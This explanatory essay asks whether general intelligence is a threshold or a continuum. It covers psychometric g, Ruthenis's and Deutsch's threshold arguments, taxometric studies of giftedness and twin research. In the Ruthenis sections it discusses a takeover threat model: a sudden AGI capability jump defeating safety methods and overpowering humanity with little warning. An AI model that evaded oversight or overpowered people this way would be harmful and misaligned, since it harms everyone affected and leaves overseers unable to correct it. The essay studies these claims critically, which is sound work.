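# Is General Intelligence a Threshold or a Continuum, and What Follows for Jumps in AI Capability?

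## What would count as a threshold in general intelligence?

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task. Psychologists have studied it in people since the early twentieth century, mostly by comparing scores on mental tests. In computer science, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a goal, and the term loosely means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. People who write about AGI disagree over whether general intelligence has a threshold. Some hold that a mind either has it or lacks it, and that AI will therefore leap in capability when it crosses the threshold. Others hold that generality comes in degrees, so AI could gradually become more general, and some doubt that it can be measured on a single scale.

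Part of the difficulty is verbal. "General" has two meanings in this debate and "threshold" has at least three.

### Test scores and the general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite unlike. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), partly from the marks of pupils at a preparatory school. The table gives his correlations for four subjects. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of marks have no tendency to rise or fall together and 1 means that they do so in perfect step. ("English" covered every lesson that teachers gave in that language, history and scripture included.)

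| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
| *g* loading (estimated from these four subjects) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Every correlation is positive. The correlation between French and English is 0.67, which means that about 45% (0.67 squared) of the variation in French marks goes along with variation in English marks. Skill at telling two musical tones apart also correlated with classics (0.60) and mathematics (0.39) across the whole school.

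The bottom row comes from a simple model. Suppose that each pupil's mark is the sum of a general part, which counts in every subject, and a part peculiar to that subject, and that the peculiar parts are unrelated to the general part and to one another. Then the correlation between any two subjects must equal the product of two numbers, one for each subject. These numbers are the *g* loadings. A *g* loading is the correlation between a test and the general factor, and the general factor, or *g*, is the statistical dimension that summarises the positive correlations among the tests. To extract *g* is to search for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed table. Here 0.95 × 0.86 gives 0.82 for classics and French, against an observed 0.83, and no product misses by much more than 0.03. (Spearman's own loadings are higher, from 0.86 for mathematics to 0.99 for classics, because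 he first corrected for errors of measurement.)

Four school subjects are an easy case, but the evidence is much broader. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) cites the psychologist John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. Carroll found positive correlations in every study, and a general factor in each that accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. The choice of tests matters little, because the general factors from two different batteries correlate highly if each battery is varied. People's rankings are also fairly stable, with test scores at age 11 correlating between 0.6 and 0.7 with scores at about 80. The cause of the correlations between tests is unknown, and *What Is IQ?* explains them without a general ability.

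A single factor does not fully explain the correlations between tests. Memory tests, for example, correlate more closely with one another than their *g* loadings would predict, and so do tests of speed. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model accounts for this by adding two levels below *g*. The first contains eight to ten broad abilities, depending on the version, such as fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The second contains narrow abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky, 2025) puts their number at more than 80.

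The shared name suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023) recounts in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons. Carroll put *g* at the top and thought it might reflect something biological, though he conceded that it could be a mathematical artifact. Horn rejected *g* as a statistical abstraction that matched no real ability in the brain. McGrew therefore separates psychometric *g*, the factor derived from test scores, from theoretical *g*, the still unidentified brain mechanism that would produce that factor. Reserving *g* for the statistical factor is safest.

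An IQ score is a person's overall result on a battery of such tests, relative to other people of the same age. Test makers convert the raw totals so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. IQ is a good estimate of how someone ranks on *g*, but it doesn't measure an amount, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice as much *g* as an IQ of 70. The conversion also forces the scores into a bell curve, so a smooth curve of IQ scores cannot, on its own, show that there is no gap in the underlying ability.

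### The other meaning of "general"

In AI research, "general" usually describes how broad a mind's competence is. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could play only Go, whereas a person can learn Go, cookery and tax law with no inborn knack for any of them. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, object that the goals must also be new to the agent, because otherwise it could succeed through practice rather than intelligence.

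Competence in this sense distinguishes people from chimpanzees, or a person from AlphaGo. *g* comes from comparing people with other people, and either can exist without the other. Suppose someone times a set of pocket calculators on addition, multiplication and square roots. The ones with fast chips are fast at everything, so the times correlate and a strong general factor appears, although none of the calculators can do anything except arithmetic. Now suppose a thousand exact copies of one very versatile person take a set of tests. Apart from chance slips, they would all get the same scores, so there would be no differences to correlate and no *g*, even though each copy is as versatile as the original.

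A large *g* therefore does not make a mind general in the wide sense, and the fact that *g* comes in degrees does not show that breadth of competence does too. The two senses are somewhat related, since both kinds of generality would be surprising if different cognitive tasks had nothing in common. They are still easy to confuse, because some writers deliberately apply the psychologists' sense to machines. Gignac and Szodorai, for example, describe AGI as the variance that AI systems' performances share.

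Even for a single person, *g* is a poor guide to how mental abilities relate to one another. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on 101 young adults who did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. How each person's scores rose and fell together varied from individual to individual, and it differed greatly from the pattern researchers find when they compare people.

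### Kinds and degrees

A trait is categorical if people fall into distinct kinds, and dimensional if they differ only by degree. Blood group is categorical because a person's blood is type A, B, AB or O, and nobody is partway from A to O. Height is dimensional. A minimum height of 1.40 metres for a fairground ride divides children into two groups, but the operator chose that cutoff, and a child of 1.39 metres is much more like one of 1.41 metres than like one of 1.10 metres.

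De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, offer stricter criteria. Groups are category-like when their members are alike and the groups differ in kind, and dimension-like when their members vary and the groups differ only in amount. Hybrids are possible, and De Boeck and colleagues treat being category-like as a matter of degree. *Categories and Dimensions* notes that researchers often choose between the two pictures out of personal preference or disciplinary habit, although statistical methods exist for testing which one fits the data.

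### Three claims about thresholds

Someone who says that general intelligence has a threshold may be making any of these claims:

- **Population threshold:** people fall into two groups, those with general intelligence and those without it.
- **Mechanism threshold:** general intelligence rests on a mechanism that a mind either has or lacks.
- **Performance threshold:** results improve abruptly once ability passes a certain level.

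Each can be true while the other two are false. For example, a pan of water on a steady flame at sea level warms gradually until it boils at 100 °C, which is a performance threshold. But boiling water has no special part that hot water lacks, and pans of water do not come in two kinds. The equivalent in a mind would be ability that grows smoothly until it is enough for tasks the mind had always failed.

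Engines illustrate a mechanism threshold, since every working car has an engine and an ordinary bicycle does not. Speed rises gradually with engine power, and the weakest engine would barely move the car. Comparing cars with one another would not reveal the threshold, because they all have engines. If general intelligence is like this, every human has the mechanism and chimpanzees lack it, and tests on humans measure only how well it works.

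For a population threshold, put fifty trained marathon runners in a hall with fifty people who never exercise. Stamina divides the hall into two groups with nobody in between. The runners have no organ that the others lack, though, and each week of training adds only a little to the distance a person can run. (By the criteria of De Boeck and colleagues this is a hybrid, because the groups differ in amount and not in quality.)

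Evidence that bears on one of these claims may not bear on the others. If adults' abilities turned out to form one continuous spread, that would count heavily against a population threshold but leave the case for a mechanism threshold almost unchanged, since a mechanism that everybody has creates no division among people. Nor would proof of a mechanism establish that AI capability will jump, because the first machine to have it might have a poor version, much as the first engines were poor. Such a machine could learn across many domains and still do worse than people in most of them, so "general" and "human-level" should not be treated as synonyms. Some definitions of AGI stress breadth, while others stress the level of skill.

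### Measuring a jump

For AI, the practical worry about thresholds is that crossing one might bring a sudden advance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of the arguments for expecting a jump, provides a useful measure of suddenness. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. For example, AI Impacts identifies a discontinuity of a bit over five years in computer chess ratings in 2007.

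How many years of progress a jump represents depends on how one draws the trend. Suppose a score doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, and a new system then scores 64. The jump from 8 to 64 is three doublings, or three years of progress. If the trend is instead a straight line at the latest rate of 4 points a year, the same jump represents fourteen years. AI Impacts uses judgement to choose the trend, and that choice can determine whether a particular advance counts as discontinuous.

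AI Impacts leaves measures that start at zero out of its count. The number of AGI systems in the world, for example, will go from none to one on some particular day. By the arithmetic above, that is an infinitely large jump, whether the new system is far better than the one before it or only slightly better. Very fast progress can also be continuous. If AI speeds up AI research, each step may come only a little faster than the last, even when the overall pace becomes extreme. And a jump can happen without any threshold in intelligence, for instance if a developer suddenly uses far more computing hardware than anyone had before.

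The arguments for an all-or-nothing view come first, followed by the evidence about people: whether tests divide adults into two kinds, whether those who score higher are also more general, whether children's reasoning develops in jumps, and whether some adults never reach abstract reasoning. The next question is how much of this carries over to AI. The questions after that are how steady gains in ability can produce sudden gains in results, whether one general factor describes AI systems, and whether AI progress has in fact come in jumps. The definition of milestones on the way to AGI comes after these questions because it depends on the answers.

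## Why do some people think general intelligence is all or nothing?

People who think general intelligence is all or nothing usually have a mechanism threshold in mind. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between", and that an AGI works differently from every system before it. If so, safety methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on the first AGI, and its makers may not get a second try.

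Human thought looks messy, so it may seem odd to expect one mechanism behind it. Ruthenis begins with two analogies to make the idea seem less strange.

### The analogy with Turing-completeness

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a short list of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory.

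A simple device can check whether every opening bracket in a row has a partner, using a dial with positions from 0 to 9 as its only memory. It turns the dial up for an opening bracket and down for a closing one. This works until the brackets are nested ten deep, and a dial with twenty positions would fail at a depth of twenty. If the device instead had an endless notepad and the few fixed rules of a universal machine, it could check any row of brackets, sort names or play chess, depending on the program written on the notepad. A second notepad might make it faster, but wouldn't let it compute anything new.

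Ruthenis takes Turing-completeness as proof that an important capability can be binary. A system that falls just short of it is much less capable than one that has it. He adds that a system needs very little to be Turing-complete.

Critics of the essay think the low bar undermines the analogy. Even a row of black and white cells can be Turing-complete when each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Apart from their finite memory, ordinary computers passed the threshold decades ago, and that did not make them intelligent. Later gains came from more memory and better programs, both of which come in degrees. If minds are like this, machines passed the threshold long ago. Critics also think that adding planning did not help much. AIXI, a theoretical agent, plans with every computable model of its surroundings, but they say that practical approximations to it have gained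 little from being so general.

Ruthenis replied that he does not equate general intelligence with Turing-completeness. On his account, a mind needs a way to build a model of anything and a planning algorithm that can use any such model as soon as it exists. He calls the planning algorithm general intelligence. If you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game, even in your head. Ruthenis thinks animals, by contrast, learn what a new thing is and what to do about it at the same time, through experience.

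He also says that this algorithm is all or nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is itself all or nothing. That doesn't follow, because chess programs also run on Turing-complete computers, and they range from dreadful to superhuman. So the analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't show that planning with unfamiliar ideas is all or nothing, though it may be.

### The analogy with probability theory

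Ruthenis infers from the laws of probability that some abilities may have only one correct form, so that any mind with such an ability must have it in that form. General intelligence might be one of them. A few modest requirements, chiefly that beliefs be consistent, are enough to fix the laws of probability. They rule out, for example, putting the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%. Someone with those beliefs would think it fair to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. The two tickets together cost £1.20 and pay out £1, so the buyer loses 20p whatever the weather.

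The analogy is about uniqueness, though, and a unique standard need not create a threshold. People often break the laws of probability, some more than others, and a reasoner can learn to follow them more closely in small steps. The laws also define consistent beliefs without specifying what machinery produces them.

Some people who believe in a threshold reject this analogy altogether. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people differ in kind from other animals and from the AI of his day. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that updating probabilities can only adjust or choose among guesses a mind already has. Thinking, as he defines it, has to produce new guesses.

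### Can people understand anything?

Ruthenis then argues that people already have this general ability. He says we can imagine any mathematical object, so if mathematics can describe everything in the world, we can comprehend any system in it. We do this by grouping details into larger units and learning the rules specific to those units. We treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, for example, and a mass of traders as a market. Some systems are too complicated to hold in the head, but pen and paper help, and he regards the remaining limits as quantitative.

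He also thinks any agent must develop this ability. A mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to summarise, and it can't know in advance what kinds of summary it will need. This conclusion seems too strong. A bee lives in a world far larger than its brain and copes without being able to model most of it. The argument still shows that a general modelling ability would be very useful.

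The appeal to pen and paper also runs into problems of speed and understanding. A patient clerk could carry out any program by hand, but at one step a second, a billion steps would take nearly 32 years. A computer can do that many in about a second. The clerk might not understand the result either, since someone could work through all the arithmetic in a program that translates Chinese without learning a word of the language. Critics add that people can reliably follow only tens of steps in their heads, and that minds vary widely in how well they model new domains. If a theory needs more working memory than someone has, that person may be unable to grasp it at all, even though the shortfall is only one of quantity.

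Ruthenis answered that if nobody had general intelligence, we would expect to see animals such as octopuses doing things that worked well for them but that we could never make sense of. Instead, we seem able to work out why any animal does what it does. This is some evidence that human ability is very wide, but we would see much the same if people were just a lot better at modelling than octopuses are. One critic also pointed out that the world was incomprehensible to people at first, and became less so as they pooled what they had learned over many generations.

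The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a similar argument in public. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, then leaving Meta, called human generality "simply an illusion". He said people are bad at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said no finite system is best at everything, but a general one can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis counts brains and today's large AI models as approximately general in this sense. On that definition, AI has already crossed the threshold without immediately reaching human level.

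### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation. Fourmilab's review of the book describes several other cases of what Deutsch calls a leap to universality. An alphabet can spell words nobody has invented yet, whereas a script with one picture per word needs a new picture for each new word. Similarly, in a positional system ten digits are enough to write a number of any size, while Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers grow. In both cases, a modest change in the rules removes a limit completely.

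This kind of universality is always limited to a domain. Digits alone are enough to write every whole number, but writing every fraction also takes a decimal point or a bar, and even then most numbers have no finite decimal form. People can explain a great deal that apes can't, but this doesn't show that people can explain everything.

Deutsch's main argument is that the brain is a universal computer, and any universal computer can run whatever program another can. He writes that people can therefore think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can make up for both. The hardware argument cannot be the whole case, because a laptop is a universal computer too. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that a universal machine lacks knowledge. You can program it to speak any language,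 but almost none of that knowledge comes built in. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, sees intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each suited to some problems and not others.

So Deutsch thinks the threshold must lie in software, in a program that can create explanations. He thinks such a program differs in kind from all others. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he reasons that humans have this ability and apes don't, so the instructions for it must lie in the small genetic difference between them. He finds it plausible that we are one idea away from AGI. Critics ask why a program couldn't produce some explanations and not others. Some people, for example, can work out why a car won't start but will never understand general relativity.

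### Old methods and new ones

For Ruthenis, the practical difference is between having a stock of methods and being able to make new ones. His example is large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that learn by predicting text. If you tell one that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis suggests that the model already has a method for equations with a blank for the variable's name, and that it fills in the blank. Above this method are more abstract ones, with blanks for the type of equation or the branch of mathematics, and there are similar hierarchies for philosophy or physics. The model learned all of these methods in training and can combine them in a vast number of ways, but on this account it can't create new ones.

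Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Ruthenis thought the LLMs of 2023 had a great deal of crystallised intelligence but "zero fluid intelligence". One critic instead expected a good test to find a modest amount of fluid intelligence in those models, and gradually more in later ones.

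Such a test is hard to design. An AI may play a newly invented game well only because the game resembles two it already knows. Ruthenis considered training an AI on everything people knew up to some date, then checking whether it could make the discoveries that came next. Over a short period, the AI might succeed by combining ideas already in print. Over a long one, such as 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too. He thought a period in between might work, but didn't know how to find it.

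Ruthenis also concedes that a large enough stock of methods would eventually amount to full general intelligence, because an AI that has learned a hundred board games may be able to play the hundred and first. He thinks this would be an extremely inefficient way to get there, but his concession allows for a gradual route to the same abilities. The all-or-nothing claim is therefore about how a mind works internally, and two minds that work differently might perform equally well.

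Another objection accepts that universality is binary but denies that anything jumps when a mind reaches it. Underlying traits, such as how complex and how general a system's learned methods are, could grow smoothly until they pass some critical value. For example, suppose that each new idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, each of those leads to *r* more, and so on. One idea then produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … ideas, which is finite only when *r* is below 1, where it equals 1/(1 − *r*).

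| Further ideas per idea (*r*) | Total ideas from one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | unlimited |

A chain of ideas eventually runs out unless each idea leads, on average, to more than one new idea. But a mind that averages 0.99 is already very productive, and not much changes just past 1. At 1.01, each round of ideas is only 1% larger than the last, so doubling takes about 70 rounds.

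Ruthenis replied that crossing the line makes a system self-sustaining. Before that, it improves only when training or trial and error corrects it from outside. Afterwards, it can build new concepts from its own earlier ones at the speed of thought, without waiting for experiments. His critic answered that AI research already has feedback loops, since better AI helps people build better AI, and saw no reason why the new loop should be much stronger. To show how much a fast thinker could extract from existing data, Ruthenis pointed to AI that predicts protein folding better than any hand-devised method. The example also supports the other side, because that AI was narrow.

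### Does having limits make generality a matter of degree?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Ruthenis lists among those who share his outlook, defends generality against a different objection, that no mind can solve every problem. For example, a hash function scrambles a text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. Someone could scramble a random text and write a tiny program that stores the original. Given the string, the program would output the text at once, while a superintelligence might never find it.

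People can be remarkably different from chimpanzees even if no intelligence is perfectly general and minds differ only in how many problems they can solve. Yudkowsky calls the opposite conclusion an instance of the continuum fallacy, the mistake of dismissing a difference because it lies on a scale. No vehicle can go everywhere, for example, but a helicopter is still remarkably different from a bicycle. The lack of a perfectly general mind therefore doesn't rule out a sharp jump in an AI's generality.

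He is right about the fallacy, but exposing it only removes a bad argument against jumps and gives no reason to expect one. Yudkowsky also suggests that what people have and chimpanzees lack is some set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, rather than a single mechanism. He says that nobody knows how many items are on the list, and if it is long, they could arrive one at a time. He allows that an AI could be more general than people, for example by rewriting itself so that it could program without mistakes. Ruthenis considers this disagreement mostly about wording. In his terms, people have the complete algorithm, but it cannot alter certain parts of their minds.

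### Why the effects might come late

Modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built cities, which is evidence against a leap as soon as the mechanism appears. Ruthenis therefore allows for a delay. When the mechanism first forms, it may have little computing power, instincts may override it, and the mind may seldom use it or lack skill in directing it. Deutsch attributes the delay to culture. He thinks early societies used thought to copy their traditions faithfully and suppressed any departure from them, so there was almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. Critics of the threshold expect knowledge to accumulate slowly at first, so they need no special explanation for the delay.

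Ruthenis doubts that engineers would manage to use the delay to study a weak AGI before it became dangerous. A weak AGI would still run mostly on its older methods, so engineers experimenting on it would learn mainly about those, and from the outside it would look like any other capable AI. The delay might also be very short. LLMs already use far more computing power than he thinks a minimal AGI needs, so a general mechanism that formed inside one could become superhuman within a few steps of training.

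Critics asked why the jump should not stop at or below human level, since people have the mechanism and no individual can take over the world. They suggested that developers could add computing power slowly and watch what happened. Ruthenis accepted that this could work in principle, but thought engineers would need much better tools for looking inside an AI to catch the right moment. His forecast of a sudden leap thus depends on how much spare computing power is available when the mechanism forms, not only on the claim that general intelligence is binary. The delay before the mechanism has visible effects also makes the theory harder to test, because a mechanism without visible effects looks the same as no mechanism. Ruthenis even granted that many animals might have the general algorithm and run it on poorer material.

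### What the view predicts

When a reader asked whether any humans have the property, Ruthenis answered that nearly all do. He expects them to differ in working memory, in *g*, and in how often and how skilfully they use the mechanism, so he would predict a smooth spread of test scores. A large group of healthy adults who could not learn to reason about anything new, however they were taught, would count against his view.

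Deutsch goes further and claims that even people who struggle with basic literacy could learn quantum computing in the right circumstances. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel cited a national literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that so many people could not have defective brains, so their difficulty had to be one of software, meaning ideas, culture and what they want to learn. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that the twins share. That is possible, but he could not say what the trait was. The threshold view could be true even if he is wrong about the twins, since everyone could have the mechanism and still inherit a better or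 worse version of it.

Deutsch and Ruthenis both think there is no higher kind of thinking than ours, but they disagree about how dangerous AGI would be. Deutsch expects AGIs to be people. He dismisses the fear that faster hardware would make them uniquely dangerous, because the same hardware could speed up human thought. Ruthenis thinks that more computing power and fewer internal restrictions would be enough for an AGI to overpower us. He expects its abilities to rise sharply with little outward warning, and compares this to grokking, in which a neural network abruptly masters a task late in training.

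Ruthenis has also made testable forecasts. His later essay *A Bear Case* predicted that scaling LLMs up to GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring "nothing paradigm-shifting". Commenting in September 2025 on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, he was more certain than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI, though he gave them about a 20% chance of transforming the world or causing a catastrophe anyway. Deutsch has agreed that a future GPT-8 would show convincing evidence of general intelligence if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed this example to him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

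## Do intelligence tests divide adults into two kinds?

The population threshold claim is the easiest of the three to check, because psychologists have test scores for millions of adults. If some adults have general intelligence and others lack it, the scores should show signs of two groups. The smooth bell curve of IQ scores doesn't rule out two groups, because test makers scale the scores to fit that curve, and even a natural bell curve can contain two overlapping groups.

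### Why a bell curve settles little

Suppose 100 adults take a test marked out of 1,000. Fifty score between 100 and 200, and the other fifty score between 800 and 900. To convert the marks to IQs, the test maker ranks all 100 people and gives each rank the score it would have on the IQ bell curve. The best of the low group gets 99.8 and the worst of the high group gets 100.2, so the conversion shrinks a gap of at least 600 marks to less than half an IQ point.

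Raw scores are not much better evidence. If two groups' scores overlap, they can form a single hump. When the groups are the same size and each forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, two humps appear only if the averages are more than 30 points apart. Raw scores can also show a gap when ability varies smoothly. On a test of fifty versions of one trick question, most people would get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, depending on whether they saw the trick.

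### How taxometric analysis works

In the 1960s the American psychologist Paul Meehl began to develop taxometric analysis, which depends less on the shape of any one set of scores. It looks for a hidden group in the way several measures relate to one another. In a room of cats and dogs, for example, weight is related to barking, because dogs are heavier and bark more. Among the cats alone, weight has nothing to do with barking. A relationship that is strong across the whole sample but disappears within each part of it suggests that the sample contains two kinds.

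Ruscio and Wang describe the main procedures in *Taxometric Analysis*, including MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"). The researcher lines people up by their scores on one test, cuts the line at some point, and calculates how much better the people above the cut do, on average, on a second test than the people below it. The researcher then repeats this with the cut in different places, typically 50 along the line.

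The table shows the result for two imaginary populations. In both, the second test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In one population, a fifth of people average 120 on the second test and the rest average 95. The first test separates these two groups perfectly but is otherwise unrelated to the second test. The other population has no such groups, and the two tests correlate at 0.5.

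| Share of people above the cut | Difference in points, two groups | Difference in points, no groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 25.0 | 13.1 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 16.3 |

If there are two groups, the difference between people above and below the cut is largest when the cut falls between the groups. If there are no separate groups, the difference is smallest when the cut is in the middle and grows as the cut moves towards either end, because a cut near an end compares a few extreme people with everybody else.

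Another procedure, MAXEIG, needs at least three tests. The researcher again lines people up by their scores on one test, then slides a window along the line and measures how closely the other tests vary together inside it. This association is strong where the window holds a mixture of two kinds of people and weak where it holds only one kind, so a peak again points to two groups. On a continuum, the association stays roughly constant along the line. In L-Mode, the researcher combines all the tests into one estimated score per person and checks whether the distribution of those scores has one hump or two.

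Real curves are seldom this clean, so researchers simulate two populations, one with two groups and one that is a continuum. Both match the real data in sample size, score distributions and correlations. The researchers run the same procedures on many samples from each and see which set of curves the real curve resembles more.

The comparison curve fit index measures that resemblance on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the real curve's distance from the continuum curve, divided by the sum of its distances from the continuum and two-group curves. If the real curve is 1 unit from the continuum curve and 3 units from the two-group curve, the index is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, which favours a continuum. An index of 0.75 favours two groups just as strongly, and 0.5 favours neither.

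Researchers average the index over several procedures and treat values near 0.5 with caution. Ruscio and Wang report that drawing no conclusion from values between 0.40 and 0.60 eliminates most errors. A narrower band, from 0.45 to 0.55, leaves fewer results undecided but allows more errors. An artificial data set that Ruscio and Wang built with two groups scored 0.893. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports 0.316 for traits such as a lack of guilt and empathy, which clearly indicates a continuum.

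### Are high scorers a separate group?

Toffalini, Borella and colleagues (2025), in *Intellectual giftedness in adult lifespan*, applied the method to 2,173 Italians aged 16 to 90 who had taken the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. They counted the 111 people with an IQ of 125 or more as gifted and tested whether they formed a distinct group.

| | MAMBAC | MAXEIG | L-Mode | Mean index |
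|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subtests | 0.436 | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.438 |
| Fifteen subtests | 0.424 | 0.442 | 0.490 | 0.452 |

Toffalini and colleagues read any mean below 0.50 as support for a continuum. Both means are inconclusive under the more cautious rule. Under the narrower rule, the mean for ten subtests falls just outside the ambiguous band and the mean for fifteen falls just inside it. The results lean slightly towards a continuum.

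The data were not ideal for the method either. Ruscio and Wang recommend that the suspected group make up at least 10% of the sample, but the gifted made up only 5.1%. They also recommend that the tests correlate at no more than 0.30 within each group. Among everyone of a given age, the average correlation between subtests ranged from just above 0.30 in the youngest adults to about 0.55 in the oldest, and leaving out the gifted would lower those figures only a little. Ruscio and Wang add that other strengths in the data can make up for such shortfalls. The sample was large, for instance, and included 111 gifted people, well above the recommended minimum of 50.

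A bigger problem with this test of a population threshold is that Toffalini and colleagues compared the real data only with a population whose top 5% stood apart. A line there, at IQ 125, would deny general intelligence to about 95% of adults. Hardly anyone believes that, and someone who believes in a threshold would put it much lower. Ruscio and Wang describe a wider search, in which the researcher repeats the comparison with groups that make up 2.5% of the population, then 5%, and so on up to 97.5%. A search like that in a much larger sample would be a fairer test.

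Toffalini and colleagues also compared real gifted people with simulated ones. They used a computer to draw 10,000 artificial samples from a population with the same averages and correlations as the real one but no separate groups, and picked out everyone with an IQ of 125 or more. If gifted people are just the upper end of a continuum, the real and simulated ones should have the same strengths and weaknesses. Among younger adults, they did. Both were less outstanding in speed than in other abilities, because speed is less closely tied to the overall score at that age, so choosing people by their overall score selects less strongly for speed. The resulting pattern could be mistaken for a peculiarity of gifted minds.

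From about the age of 50, the real gifted people scored up to 6 points higher than the simulated ones on visual tasks such as assembling patterns from blocks. Toffalini and colleagues suggest that people need good visual skills to stay exceptionally able in old age. Each age band had only 8 to 23 gifted people, so the difference may not appear in a larger sample. Even if it did, it would be weak evidence of a threshold in general intelligence, because it involves only one ability and appears only in later life.

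Results for other traits make it more likely that intelligence is a continuum. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 317 taxometric findings, mostly on personality and mental disorder, and those that favoured a continuum outnumbered the rest by five to one. Studies without simulated comparison data found separate groups far more often, so many of the older findings of groups are probably spurious. Intelligence may not follow the same pattern, though, and autism was among the six traits with the best evidence for a separate group. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have rarely used the taxometric method on neurodevelopmental conditions, which include intellectual disability.

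### Do very able people owe their ability to different causes?

If very able people were a separate kind, their ability might have causes that play no part in ordinary differences. Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues call this the discontinuity hypothesis in *Thinking positively* (2015). One version attributes excellence mainly to early experience and long practice, even if genes matter a great deal for everyone else. Another, from the psychologist David Lykken, attributes genius to rare combinations of genes that have their effect only together, which would explain how it can appear in an unremarkable family. According to the continuity hypothesis, the same causes apply to everyone, and very able people have better circumstances and more of the many gene variants that each raise ability slightly.

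To compare the hypotheses, Shakeshaft and colleagues used the test that the Swedish armed forces gave to nearly all 18-year-old men between 1968 and 2010. From the records of 3 million men they identified about 360,000 pairs of brothers, some 9,000 of them twins. The test had a nine-point scale, and the 5% who scored 9 had IQs above about 125.

The main technique, DeFries–Fulker analysis, measures how far the brothers of high scorers fall back towards the average. The top group averaged 1.98 standard deviations above the population average, their fraternal twins 0.95 and their identical twins 1.39. Fraternal twins therefore kept 48% of the top group's advantage, and identical twins kept 70%.

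Both kinds of twin grow up together, so the extra 22 percentage points presumably come from the extra genes that identical twins share. Identical twins share all the genes that vary between people and fraternal twins share about half, so the 22 points reflect about half of the genetic effect. Doubling them gives an estimate that 44% of the top group's advantage is genetic. This share is called the group heritability, and a fuller statistical model gave an estimate of 40%.

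Most of the brothers were not in the top group, which bears on whether intelligence is continuous. If a single dominant gene put people in that group, about half of their brothers and nearly all of their identical twins would normally be there too, and the remaining brothers would be average. Only 21% of non-twin brothers and 45% of identical twins were in the top group, with a score of 9. The non-twin brothers as a whole averaged an IQ of about 112, as one would expect if they had inherited some of many small advantages.

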